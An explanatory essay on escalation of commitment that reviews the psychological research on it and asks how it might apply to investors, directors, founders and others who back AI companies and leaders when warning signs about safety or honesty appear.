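# Escalation of commitment among AI leaders and their backers when evidence of risk appears

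## What is escalation of commitment, and what would count as a case among AI backers?

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a chosen course, or defending it harder, after evidence that it is failing, and beyond what its prospects justify. The investment may be money, time, effort or reputation. Psychologists and management scholars have studied the pattern since Barry Staw published an experiment on it in 1976, and they have reported it in bank lending, staff appraisals, stock forecasts and professional basketball. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a natural place to look for it next because a few companies and their leaders have attracted enormous sums and much public praise, and some of the later evidence is unwelcome to the people who gave the money or the praise.

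Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, an encyclopedia entry, reserve the term for cases where someone invests more despite objective evidence that continuing is unwise. They point out that more money is often the right answer to a disappointing result. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, describe it more loosely as continued commitment to an initial choice despite increasingly negative outcomes. By that description, every investor who stayed invested through a bad year would be a case. The stricter definition is harder to apply because someone has to judge what the prospects were, but only it limits the term to mistakes.

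### The elements of an escalation situation

Suppose an investor, Maya, puts $10 million into a start-up that makes warehouse robots. She found the company herself and argued for it to her partners. A year later, two of its three trial customers have cancelled, and the founder asks for another $10 million to finish the product. Maya now estimates a one-in-five chance of a sale that would bring her $30 million, and otherwise expects nothing. The new money would therefore return $6 million on average, $4 million less than it costs, but she invests it anyway.

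The story contains five elements:

1. an earlier choice (the first $10 million);
2. responsibility for it (Maya picked the company);
3. bad news (the cancellations);
4. a chance to continue or stop (the founder's request);
5. continuing more than the prospects warrant (paying $10 million for something worth $6 million).

Researchers mostly treat responsibility as a cause of escalation, so it is not among the defining properties that Dhanda and colleagues set out, which are an initial choice with resources behind it, negative feedback, and an opportunity to carry on or withdraw. Kelly and Milkman report that people are more likely to put further resources into a bad investment if they originally endorsed it, but a colleague who inherited Maya's investment could make the same error. Responsibility still belongs among the elements here because most of the people at issue in AI made the initial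 choice themselves.

Maya's first $10 million is a sunk cost, meaning a past cost that no present choice can recover, so the calculation rightly leaves it out. If the chance of a sale were one in two, another $10 million would return $15 million on average, and Maya should invest it. She would then have spent $20 million in total for an expected return of $15 million, but that expected loss of $5 million is smaller than the $10 million she would lose by stopping.

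Escalation is a decision that goes further than the prospects warrant, whatever led to it. People often confuse it with sunk-cost reasoning, which is only one of its causes. Someone who thinks "I have put in ten million, I can't stop now" may still make the right decision, as they would if the odds were even. Kelly and Milkman describe several other causes, including noticing only the evidence that favours the original choice and not wanting to admit a failure in front of other people.

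### Persistence, loyalty and fraud

With even odds, Maya's second payment would be ordinary persistence. Giving up too early is also an error, and it can be just as expensive. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, studied both errors with a poker-like card game that people played against a computer for real money. In some rounds the players had made the earlier bets themselves, and in others the computer had made them. Players were more willing to keep betting when the earlier bets were their own, which kept them in hands they should have dropped. When they were less willing, they were more likely to drop hands they should have kept. So holding on through bad news does not by itself show that a backer has poor judgement.

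Loyalty also differs from escalation. Maya might pay because the founder is a friend and she promised to see him through. If she knows the odds and accepts the loss, she has misjudged nothing, though her partners may object if the money is theirs. Fraud involves deception about the facts. If Maya tells her partners that the trials went well to get the second $10 million from them, she has understood the bad news and hidden it. If the founder hid the cancellations from her, she never received the bad news, so her second payment cannot be escalation, however badly it turns out. The categories can overlap, since someone who has defended a bad decision for long enough may start to lie about it, but each requires different evidence.

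The case is harder to classify if Maya pays because a visible write-off would hurt her chances of raising her next fund. Paying may then be sensible for her but bad for the partners whose money she is spending. Kelly and Milkman count the wish to protect one's standing among the causes of escalation, while an economist might call it a problem of incentives, and both descriptions fit. The case shows that "what the prospects justify" is incomplete until one says whose prospects, and that question becomes much larger in AI.

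### What is different about AI

Three companies matter most to the AI cases. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with Sam Altman among its founders. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, names co-founders Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry uses to train and run its models.

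None of the three looks like Maya's start-up. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its third fiscal quarter of 2027, which ended in October 2026, up 103% in a year. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion. Most investment in such companies needs no psychological explanation, because people invest in things that are doing well. When Dhanda and colleagues reran Staw's experiment, participants gave more money to an earlier choice after good results than after bad ones.

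Bad news in AI often concerns a leader's honesty or a product's safety rather than financial losses. Suppose Maya's robots sell, revenue doubles, and the second $10 million now looks like the best decision of her career. Then an engineer tells her that the robots sometimes keep moving after a worker presses the stop button, and that the founder has assured customers otherwise. The engineer's report is a warning sign, meaning evidence that should lower confidence in a leader or a system, whether or not it proves wrongdoing or danger.

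Whether the course is "failing" depends on why Maya backed it. If she wanted a return, it is succeeding. If she invested because the founder promised the safest robots on the market, the engineer has told her that it is failing, and rising revenue doesn't change that. The distinction matters in AI because some founders and supporters have given safety as a reason for a company to exist, so they can be judged by that purpose. Shareholders who never said they cared about safety cannot escalate by that standard, though they may be open to criticism on other grounds.

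The losses also fall on different people. A bad loan costs the bank that made it, but the worker struck by the robot owns no shares in the company, so Maya's calculation of her own returns leaves out his injury. Counting it may turn a good investment into a bad course of action. If Maya sees this clearly and continues because someone else will bear the harm, she is knowingly profiting at other people's expense, which is an older and simpler problem than escalation and more blameworthy than a bias. Escalation occurs when her stake in the company leads her to rate the danger lower than the evidence supports.

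In the extreme case, the outsiders are everyone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted Anthropic's warning to prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such filings list every conceivable hazard, partly as legal protection, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks this outcome is. Mowshowitz thought the filing as a whole played down the danger. Still, because of the warning, people who buy the shares cannot later claim that they weren't told of the risk.

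Dangers like that give no feedback in time. Maya's cancelled trials were a warning she could have acted on while little had been lost. People learn from a catastrophe only after it happens, and they learn very little from the quiet years before it. A technology might carry no risk of disaster, or it might carry a 2% risk each year. Five years without a disaster are certain in the first case and still about 90% likely in the second (0.98⁵). Somebody who began by thinking the two cases equally likely would, after those five years, still give the dangerous one a 47% probability. A backer who says "people have been predicting trouble for years and nothing has happened" is citing real but weak evidence.

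Warning signs about advanced AI tend to be indirect, such as a test result, a near miss, a resignation or a complaint from a colleague, and people can read most of them in more than one way. A laboratory study, *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, gives some reason to worry about this ambiguity. Participants decided repeatedly how much to spend on marketing a software product. At first some received clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback, and half of each group also had a standard to judge it by. Then everyone received bad news. Those whose earlier feedback had been ambiguous raised their spending, and those whose feedback had been clear did not. Having a standard weakened the effect. A marketing exercise is very different from a decision about a frontier AI model, so we can infer little about AI companies from the size of the effect. It may also be more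 reasonable to carry on when a warning sign is less clear.

Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Only the part that the company cannot cancel, resell or renegotiate is a sunk cost. An executive who treats the whole amount as already lost will find it harder to stop than the contracts make it.

### Who the backers are

A backer is anyone who has put money, authority or reputation behind an AI leader, company or system. Investors are the most obvious example. They have money at stake, and professional investors also rely on their record of judgement to raise more. Many can sell, which should make reversal easy, but a warning sign about a leader can cost them money whether or not it proves justified. When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026, the company's shares fell more than 10% before the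 market opened, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Shareholders therefore have a financial reason to hope that a charge against a valuable chief executive is false.

Directors appoint the chief executive, give him his authority and can dismiss him, but dismissing him invites questions about why they appointed him or what they had been doing since. Founders have the most tied up in one company. Huang's stake of about 3.61% made him Nvidia's fourth-largest investor, and Mowshowitz expects a special class of share to let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. A founder's wealth, job and life's work may all depend on whether the company continues on its course, and there may be nobody above him to ask whether it should.

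Politicians put in public money, permits, favourable laws and praise. They risk their record, and observers may see a change of position as weakness, as Kelly and Milkman note of decision makers generally. Researchers lend their names and spend years of their careers on the work. Some own shares in the companies they work for, and some have argued in print that a certain approach would make AI safe or that a certain laboratory was the right one to build it. Being proved wrong would cost them no money, but it may be the loss that hurts a scientist most.

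### What would establish a case

Conduct consistent with escalation of commitment does not prove that it occurred. A director may stand by a chief executive because she cannot bear to have been wrong, or because she has read the file and found the charge weak, and an outsider cannot tell which. Even repeated spending that ends badly does not by itself prove bias. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, simulated how people recommit resources to a project and produced the familiar pattern, investment past the point where benefits equal costs, without any error in the decisions. The simulation cannot show how often this happens in practice.

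In the study by Doerflinger and colleagues, visible cards fixed the odds, so the researchers could calculate whether each further bet was worth making. Nobody can make that calculation for an AI company. The next best approach is to compare people who face the same facts but differ in their involvement in past decisions. Kelly and Milkman cite research finding that banks were more likely to reduce their commitment to problem loans after a change of executives. The natural explanation is that the new executives had no past decision to defend, although they also had an interest in clearing out bad loans early, while their predecessors could still be blamed.

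The relevant evidence about an AI backer is what he knew and when, whether he was free to stop, how the prospects looked at the time, including the harm to outsiders, and whether people with the same information who had no part in the original choice judged differently. The later outcome matters much less, because reckless bets sometimes succeed. An allegation is not proof, and a backer also had to weigh the accused person's reply.

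The events at Nvidia show that a sequence of events alone may not reveal why a board backs a leader. Jensen Huang resigned amid an investigation into his relationship with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair*. That suspicion was not a finding of wrongdoing by Huang, and Nvidia has since announced that he is back as president, chief executive and director. The board could have reinstated him because it had learned the concern was groundless, or because it could not face running the company without him.

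## Why do people put more into a decision that is going wrong?

In a 1976 laboratory experiment, Staw gave everyone the same bad news but varied who had made the original choice. This is close to rerunning the Nvidia board's decision with directors who had never worked with Huang, which nobody can do. Much of the later research on escalation has been an attempt either to repeat his result or to explain it differently.

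### Staw's experiment

Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling earnings. Only one of the company's two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, could have an extra $10 million for research and development. Some students chose the division themselves and wrote a brief justification. The others learned that somebody else had already chosen. Everyone then saw results for the next five years. In one version, the chosen division had recovered while the other did badly. A second version reversed these results. Each student then divided another $20 million between the divisions.

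To the nearest million, the students gave these average amounts to the division that had received the first $10 million:

| Who made the first choice | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9 million | $13 million |
| Somebody else | $8 million | $9 million |

Only the students who had picked a division and then watched it do badly gave it more than $10 million, half of the total. Students who inherited the choice saw the same bad results but gave about $4 million less. Giving more to a struggling division can be sensible, since it may need research more than a healthy one does, but if that were the whole explanation, the two groups should have given about the same amount.

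Staw's explanation was self-justification, which means defending a past decision to keep seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as competent and right. The idea comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with something they have done. They may relieve it by changing a belief. A student who thinks "I'm a good manager" and "I picked the wrong division" can remove the conflict by deciding that the division was right all along and only needed more money.

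Staw and Frederick Fox published a follow-up in 1977 in which people made a series of funding decisions. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, cite it as further evidence that personal responsibility tends to increase spending on a failing investment. But the effect was not stable from one decision to the next. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt whose first experiment also found no evidence that the effect was stable over time. By contrast, Schmidt (1996), who studied new product development, found that the effect of responsibility did not shrink as a failing project went through its stages, even though commitment to the project generally fell. So it is unclear whether someone who defends a bad decision in the first week will still be defending it a year later.

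### Four explanations

Self-justification is only one reason Maya, the investor in warehouse robots, might pay the second $10 million. Suppose she leaves the firm just before the founder asks for the money, and her colleague Tom takes over the investment. The explanations lead to different predictions about what Tom will do.

| Explanation | Why Maya would pay | Would Tom pay too? |
|---|---|---|
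| Self-justification | Stopping would mean admitting that she chose badly | No, because he has no choice of his own to defend |
| Loss framing | She would rather gamble than accept a certain loss | Only if he also regards the first $10 million as his loss |
| Near-completion | The robot is almost finished | Yes |
| Optimism | She overrates the chance of a sale | Only if he overrates it as well |

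The second explanation comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer, following the economist Richard Thaler, applied the theory to people who have already lost money. They cite a study of racetrack betting in which long shots were most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors were behind.

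If the pain of a loss and the pleasure of a gain both grow with the square root of the amount in millions, Maya will take a bet that a newcomer would decline. A newcomer who pays $10 million for a one-in-five chance of $30 million stands to gain $20 million or lose $10 million, so the bet is worth 0.2 × √20 − 0.8 × √10, or about −1.6. Declining is worth zero, so the newcomer declines. Maya has already lost $10 million, so stopping is worth −√10, or about −3.2. If she pays another $10 million for the same chance, she ends up either $10 million ahead or $20 million behind, which is worth 0.2 × √10 − 0.8 × √20, or about −2.9. That is better than stopping, so she pays.

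This version leaves out that, in prospect theory, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. If losses hurt twice as much, stopping is worth about −6.3 and paying about −6.5, so Maya narrowly prefers to stop. The newcomer's bet would then be worth −4.2, far too low to accept. Loss framing therefore brings Maya much closer to paying than a newcomer would be, but it doesn't guarantee that she will. Prospect theory also holds that people give extra weight to certain losses, which pushes Maya back towards paying because stopping makes her loss certain.

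### Sunk costs and the wish to finish

Arkes and Blumer directly tested the influence of past spending. In one story, an airline president is developing a plane that radar cannot detect. The $10 million project is 90% complete when a competitor starts selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said the president should spend the last 10% of the money. In another story, the president has spent nothing, and an employee suggests putting $1 million into developing such a plane. The competitor's plane is again already on sale, and only 10 of 60 students approved the spending.

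Sunk costs may not explain all of this large difference. In the first story, the last $1 million completes a $10 million plane, while in the second, $1 million pays for the whole plane. Arkes and Blumer saw that the cheaper plane might seem inferior, so they ran a third version in which the president would spend $10 million from scratch. Again, 10 of 60 students approved. But these students were considering a payment ten times as large. Someone who ignores past costs could still prefer finishing a $10 million plane for $1 million to starting one for $10 million.

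The stories also mix two possible causes, money already spent and closeness to completion, because the project with the sunk cost is also the one that is nearly done. Later experiments that varied the two separately give reason to doubt that sunk-cost effects are as robust as they once seemed. Being close to the end is often a good reason to continue, since the only costs that matter are those still to come. It leads to escalation when the wish to finish outweighs the value of the finished project. Schmidt found that commitment to failing projects fell as they advanced, which suggests that bad news can overcome that wish.

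In a field experiment at Ohio University's theatre, Arkes and Blumer randomly varied the price of season tickets for the first 60 buyers, so that some paid the normal $15 and others got $2 or $7 off. Excluding people who had bought tickets as couples left 54 buyers. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The tickets gave everyone the same choice of plays, so the higher price seems to have led people to attend more often, but the evidence is thin. The groups did not differ reliably over the last five plays, and the overall analysis found no significant effect of price. Only the planned comparisons for the first half of the season were significant, and only by a one-sided test. The buyers had also received no bad news, so the study concerns sunk costs rather than escalation.

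Another of Arkes and Blumer's results undermines one of their own examples. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. More than half chose the $100 trip, which Arkes and Blumer attributed to its larger sunk cost. But when they asked other students to choose between the same two trips as free prizes, about half also chose the $100 trip. Perhaps people assume that a more expensive trip is better, even when they are told they would enjoy the cheaper one more.

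Arkes and Blumer thought that people continue because stopping would make them look wasteful. Their clearest evidence comes from a story in which someone has two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and can eat only one. Most students had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 dinner. Throwing away a dinner hardly threatens anyone's view of themselves as competent, so this looks like a plain dislike of waste.

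The airline story is also a rough test of how much personal responsibility matters. When students read about "Acme Airlines" instead of imagining themselves as its president, 64% wanted to finish the plane, compared with 85% before. Arkes and Blumer took this as some support for the role of personal involvement. But imagining oneself as president also made students more willing to start a plane from scratch, with 17% in favour compared with 5%. The gap between finishing and starting was 69 percentage points for students who imagined themselves as president and 58 points for those who did not, so most of the gap remained even when students had no decision of their own to defend.

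### Optimism about the next attempt

Arkes and Blumer asked another group to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. People who had already paid for most of it gave an average of 41, and people who had paid nothing gave 34. The researchers could not tell whether optimism led people to spend or deciding to spend made them optimistic. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since a nearly built plane is less likely to fail for technical reasons than one that has only been proposed.

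Schultze and colleagues (2012) studied how such optimism might arise. People who had started a failing course of action judged the information they found more favourably than others did, though they were no more likely to seek out favourable information. This bias accounted for part of the effect of responsibility. Self-justification and optimism may therefore be stages of one process, in which the wish to have been right makes the evidence look better. If so, a director could read every critical report about a chief executive and still think too highly of him.

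Researchers had been proposing explanations for more than 35 years when Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) compared them in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, using meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many studies. They complained that little effort had gone into examining the explanations systematically, and they assessed both the many determinants of escalation and the theories behind them. Pooling gives a steadier estimate than a single experiment can, but it doesn't correct the experiments' faults. If studies that found no effect go unpublished, the average effect comes out too high. And if the scenarios used in the experiments mixed sunk costs with near-completion, pooling the results doesn't separate them.

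Sleesman later summarised a wider review of research on entrepreneurs, government agencies and climbers on Mount Everest, in which "positivity" was a factor in all these settings. In one example, a hospital in England kept up unsafe practices for more than a decade. This case is more worrying for AI than a failed product, because patients bore the harm, as the public would if a dangerous model got out of control. However, a case history cannot show what would have happened under less optimistic managers.

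### Doubts about cognitive dissonance

Self-justification depends on dissonance theory more than the other explanations do, and two of the theory's best-known supports are now in trouble.

In the method called induced compliance, researchers ask students to write an essay arguing for something they oppose, such as a ban on alcohol on campus. They remind some students that they are free to refuse and simply instruct the others to write, then measure everyone's attitude. The students who felt free cannot tell themselves that they were only following instructions, so they should feel more dissonance and move further towards the position they defended. In a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, they moved further than the others by 2.4 standard deviations. Typical effects in social psychology are about 0.3 or 0.4, and that experiment had only ten people in each group.

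Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the test with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They found no significant difference in attitude between people who felt free to refuse and those who did not. People who wrote against their own views ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay, but this could happen without dissonance, because writing out the arguments for a position may itself persuade the writer.

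This failure matters for Staw's experiment because responsibility plays the same part there as free choice does in the essay studies. In both, people who chose freely are expected to be more troubled by what they did than people who had no choice. However, someone who has put $10 million and a career into a company has far more reason to feel uncomfortable about being wrong than someone who has written an essay on campus rules. One method's failure also does not refute a whole theory, but Sleegers and colleagues (2024), replying to comments on the replication in *When replication fails*, argued that the problem goes beyond that method, and that small samples and a lack of open-science practices are common in dissonance research.

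Cognitive dissonance theory's most famous story is also in doubt. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue her followers beforehand. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with paid observers, all posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when no flood came, the believers kept their faith and began trying to convert others. Festinger published the theory a year later.

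In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Thomas Kelly (2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the researchers knew it. He says the group was seeking converts well before the predicted date, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the group dissolved. He also accuses the researchers of fabricating psychic messages, and reports that Riecken, who had posed as a spiritual authority, later admitted having "precipitated" the climactic events.

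The group does seem to have rationalised the failure to some extent. In Thomas Kelly's summary, Martin announced a new message that morning, according to which the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light, and her followers eagerly took this news to the press. The dispute is mainly about what happened next and whether the group's eagerness for converts was new. Later observers of failed prophecies mostly saw enthusiasm fall. For instance, two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced or harmed their efforts to win converts.

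Scholars disagree about whether failed prophecies usually destroy the groups that make them. The religion scholars Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson concluded from earlier reviews that many groups survive. Thomas Kelly answers that surviving groups are easier to find and study than groups that vanish, and that two of Melton's five examples of survival fell apart immediately. Research on AI backers faces a similar difficulty, because an investor who quietly sells leaves much less of a record than one who keeps defending the company in interviews.

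If dissonance theory is weaker than psychologists believed, the other explanations for escalation are barely affected, because loss framing, near-completion, optimism and the dislike of waste don't depend on it. Arkes and Blumer had already concluded in 1985 that the theory added little to an understanding of sunk costs. The wish to look competent can also be explained without it, as a practical concern about other people's opinions. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found that observers judged people who escalated to be more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. Somebody who knows this might keep funding a bad project without feeling any inner conflict.

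### Attempts to repeat the escalation effect

Researchers have had mixed success in repeating Staw's finding. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, recreated his key condition, in which people are responsible for a choice that has gone badly, and saw no escalation. Some participants cut funding for the division they had chosen, and others gave similar amounts to both divisions. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, tested 365 people on advertising and product-design decisions and found little evidence of the bias in seven comparisons.

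Among the failed replications, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) followed Staw's procedure most closely. The researchers translated his case into Polish and analysed answers from 365 people, about one and a half times as many as in the original. Participants gave more to products that had done well than to products that had done badly, regardless of who had made the first choice. The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect. Instead of using attention checks, the researchers removed people who finished very quickly or very slowly.

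Staw's responsible students had written a justification of their first choice, but the Polish participants did not. Białek and colleagues omitted this step because Staw's hypothesis doesn't mention it and because writing about a choice also makes people remember it better. Those are fair reasons, but explaining a decision might still commit people to it more strongly than making it does.

Dhanda and colleagues, who registered their plan in advance, described their results as partial support for Staw. Białek and colleagues also mention earlier successes, including an experiment with simulated managerial decisions and another in which German participants escalated but Chinese participants did not. The effect of responsibility also appeared in the card game played for real money. The effect seems to be real in some settings, but nobody has clearly shown which ones, and the evidence doesn't justify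 assuming that responsible people will usually give more to a failing choice than to a successful one.

Where the effect does appear, people's preferences may explain it, rather than the self-justification Staw proposed. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey pointed out a flaw in the comparison between people who made the first choice and people who inherited it. People who chose the consumer division presumably preferred it, while some of those who inherited that choice would have picked the other division. If, after bad news, people give $13 million to a division they favour and $5 million to one they don't, inheritors who are evenly divided will give $9 million on average. That would produce roughly the gap Staw found without anyone trying to justify an earlier decision.

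In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that this difference in preference explained the whole effect. People who had inherited a choice they agreed with put in about as much, and persisted about as long, as people who had made it. Staw's results don't fit this perfectly, because preferences ought to matter after good news too, and the gap after good news was only about $1 million. Still, the finding makes it harder to compare an AI company's first backers with people who arrived later. The early backers may defend the company more warmly because they cannot admit a mistake, or because they always thought more highly of it, which would also explain why they backed it.

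## What does endorsing someone or something in public add?

A public endorsement is a statement of support that others can later hold the speaker to. Backers of AI companies have often praised the companies in interviews or before legislators, and many people have vouched for Sam Altman by name. By contrast, the students in Staw's experiment divided an imaginary budget on paper, and their public reputations did not depend on their choices.

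Suppose Maya tells a reporter that the founder of her robot company is the most careful engineer in the industry. She may come to think of herself as someone who believes in him. Customers, rivals and her own partners can quote the remark back at her. Some people will also act on it. A pension fund may invest, or an engineer may leave a secure job to join the company. All of this gives her reasons to keep defending the founder, but some are better than others. Protecting her self-image and reputation serves only Maya, whereas she owes something to the pension fund and the engineer because they relied on what she said.

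### Private and public commitment

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tried to separate commitment to oneself from commitment to an audience. Participants said which of several lines matched another in length, while other people gave wrong answers. Some first wrote down their own judgement and signed it, knowing the experimenters would collect the sheet. Others wrote on a sheet they expected to throw away, or on a child's erasable pad they wiped clean each time, and the rest wrote nothing. Those who wrote nothing gave in to the group most often. Those who used the pad gave in somewhat less often and those who wrote on paper much less often, but it made little difference whether anyone else would see the paper.

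Some of the apparent effect of publicity may therefore come from putting an opinion into definite words. An investor who wrote a confidential memo in favour of a founder might find it about as hard to change their mind as one who gave an interview. In this experiment, people were right to hold firm because the group was wrong, but commitment also helps people resist good reasons for changing their minds.

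### Saving face

Two early studies put more weight on other people's opinions. Brockner, Rubin and Lang (1981), in *Face-Saving and Entrapment*, concluded that people keep investing in a failing course of action partly to save face. In *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), Fox and Staw had participants play an administrator whose policy was doing badly. Participants stuck to the policy more when their job was insecure and when the policy had met resistance. A chief executive with a sceptical board is in much the same position, since he may lose his job if he admits a mistake. A founder whom nobody can dismiss has one less reason to escalate, though he may care just as much about his reputation.

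Later researchers who varied the audience directly found a smaller effect. In one experiment by Dorison and colleagues, 1,589 people decided whether to finish a product after learning that a competitor had launched a better one. Some knew that a stranger would see the decision and could consider it when choosing how much money to send them. The others knew that the stranger would never see it. Both groups escalated about equally often. The odds of escalating were 5% higher for people with an observer, with a margin of error from 16% lower to 32% higher. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may already have absorbed how others would judge them, so they don't need an actual audience. That would fit Deutsch and Gerard's result, but this experiment cannot confirm it, because people who didn't care about their reputation would also have behaved the same way in both conditions.

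In *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, John, Jeong and colleagues (2019) reported that people were less likely to change their answer when they expected more people to evaluate their decision. They asked 816 people why an indigenous community in Chile had refused a power company's money, then showed each person an interview that contradicted their answer. Of those who expected one evaluator, 56.3% changed their answer, compared with 50.6% of those who expected twenty.

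John and colleagues concluded that people back down more easily in relative privacy. But with about 400 people in each group, a difference at least as large as the one they found would occur about one time in ten even if privacy had no effect. Their stronger statistical result seems to describe only half the sample. Some participants earned a bonus for appearing confident and others for showing good judgement, and the published figures imply that privacy had almost no effect under one of these two bonuses.

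The stakes in both experiments were far lower than those an investor faces when she turns against a company she has praised on television. An anonymous participant who changed her mind in front of twenty strangers stood to lose a few cents. The real effect of an audience could be much larger, but these studies don't show that it is.

Ronay and colleagues (2017) reported in *Pride Before the Fall* that overconfident people were more likely to escalate commitments they had made in public. If overconfident people also make more endorsements, a company's most vocal backers could be the slowest to withdraw support.

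### Accountability before and after taking a position

Expecting to explain oneself can improve a person's thinking if they have not yet stated a position. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability*, asked people for their thoughts and attitudes on controversial political issues. Some expected to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Those who did not know the other person's views and had not yet stated their own considered more sides of the issue and anticipated objections. Those who had already stated a position put their effort into defending it, and their thinking became more rigid.

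Making people accountable before they take a position also has a drawback. People who had not yet committed themselves, and who knew their listener's politics, shifted their stated views towards the listener's. An investment committee that must explain its decisions to an enthusiastic chairman may likewise come to share the chairman's enthusiasm.

Demanding that someone explain their endorsement of a company could strengthen their commitment to it. For example, if Maya has endorsed a company and a journalist asks her every month whether she still trusts the founder, she may get used to saying yes. It may help to judge her on how she reached her decision rather than on how it turned out, which researchers call process accountability.

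### Stock analysts with unusual forecasts

The best field evidence comes from analysts at brokerage firms, who publish forecasts of companies' earnings for clients. In *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, Beshears and Milkman (2011) studied data on 6,202 analysts and 3,513 companies from January 1990 to March 2008. The data included 130,499 pairs of forecasts, each pair made by one analyst before and after a company announced its quarterly earnings.

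Beshears and Milkman studied what analysts do when an unusual forecast turns out to be wrong. Suppose the typical analyst expects a company to earn $1.00 a share this quarter, one analyst expects $1.10, and the company reports $0.90. Her forecast was too high by more than her colleagues' forecasts. Beshears and Milkman measured how far such analysts then moved their forecasts for the whole year, compared with others who had made an error of the same size. They also allowed for each analyst's usual behaviour towards each company, so that a few consistently stubborn analysts would not produce the result.

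For a share priced at $100, an analyst whose quarterly forecast had matched the consensus moved her yearly forecast by 5.7 cents for every additional 10 cents of error in the quarterly one. An analyst whose quarterly forecast had been one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the forecasts were spread) from the consensus, on the wrong side, moved hers by 3.8 cents, about a third less.

Beshears and Milkman found that the outliers' forecasts became more accurate when recalculated without the average amount of stubbornness. If the outliers had been stubborn because they knew something their colleagues did not, this change should have made the forecasts less accurate. The forecasts would have been most accurate if the outliers had reacted slightly more strongly than analysts at the consensus.

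Stubbornness did not seem to help analysts' careers either. The magazine *Institutional Investor* surveys clients and names about 380 analysts a year as "All-Americans", an honour associated with higher pay. Analysts who stuck to unusual forecasts after a bad quarter were less likely to win, even when their forecasts for the rest of the year turned out better than revised ones would have. The difference was small. A typical analyst with no previous award had a 4.0% chance of winning, and one standard deviation more stubbornness reduced it by 0.3 percentage points. Beshears and Milkman describe this part of their work as exploratory.

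Their main result held both before and after a regulatory investigation in 2002 and 2003 that led firms to separate analysts from investment bankers. However, the analysts most like an AI backer are optimists who get bad news. For them, the estimated effect after the investigation was smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of publicity, because all the analysts had published their forecasts. It compares only unusual public opinions with ordinary ones. Beshears and Milkman suggest that an analyst who disagrees with her peers puts extra effort into supporting her view and then finds it harder to give up, though she may simply trust her own information too much. Under either explanation, someone who praised an AI company when few others did would be slower to abandon it than someone who praised it when many others did.

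### Do audiences punish a change of mind?

People who fear that a reversal will make them look bad are partly right. In research by Dorison and colleagues, observers entrusted more money to people who chose to finish a product that a competitor had already beaten than to people who chose not to. They also thought those who finished had more integrity and goodwill, though not clearly more ability.

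This trust was partly justified. When participants made the decision themselves and then chose how much of any money they received to return, those who finished the product returned 35%, against 31% for those who stopped. In a doctoral dissertation, Umphres (2020), one of Dorison's co-authors, found that observers rated people who continued as more competent, warm and confident only if there had been an earlier investment. Without one, observers preferred people who declined to invest. Observers therefore seem to reward consistency rather than boldness in general.

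Leaders risk more damage to their reputation when they reverse a position they defended in moral terms. In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) studied reactions to leaders who changed their minds on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some leaders had first defended their position on moral grounds, others on practical grounds. Audiences mostly saw hypocrisy when leaders abandoned a moral position, though the researchers had thought they might see courage. They also considered such leaders less effective and less worthy of support, according to the University of Utah.

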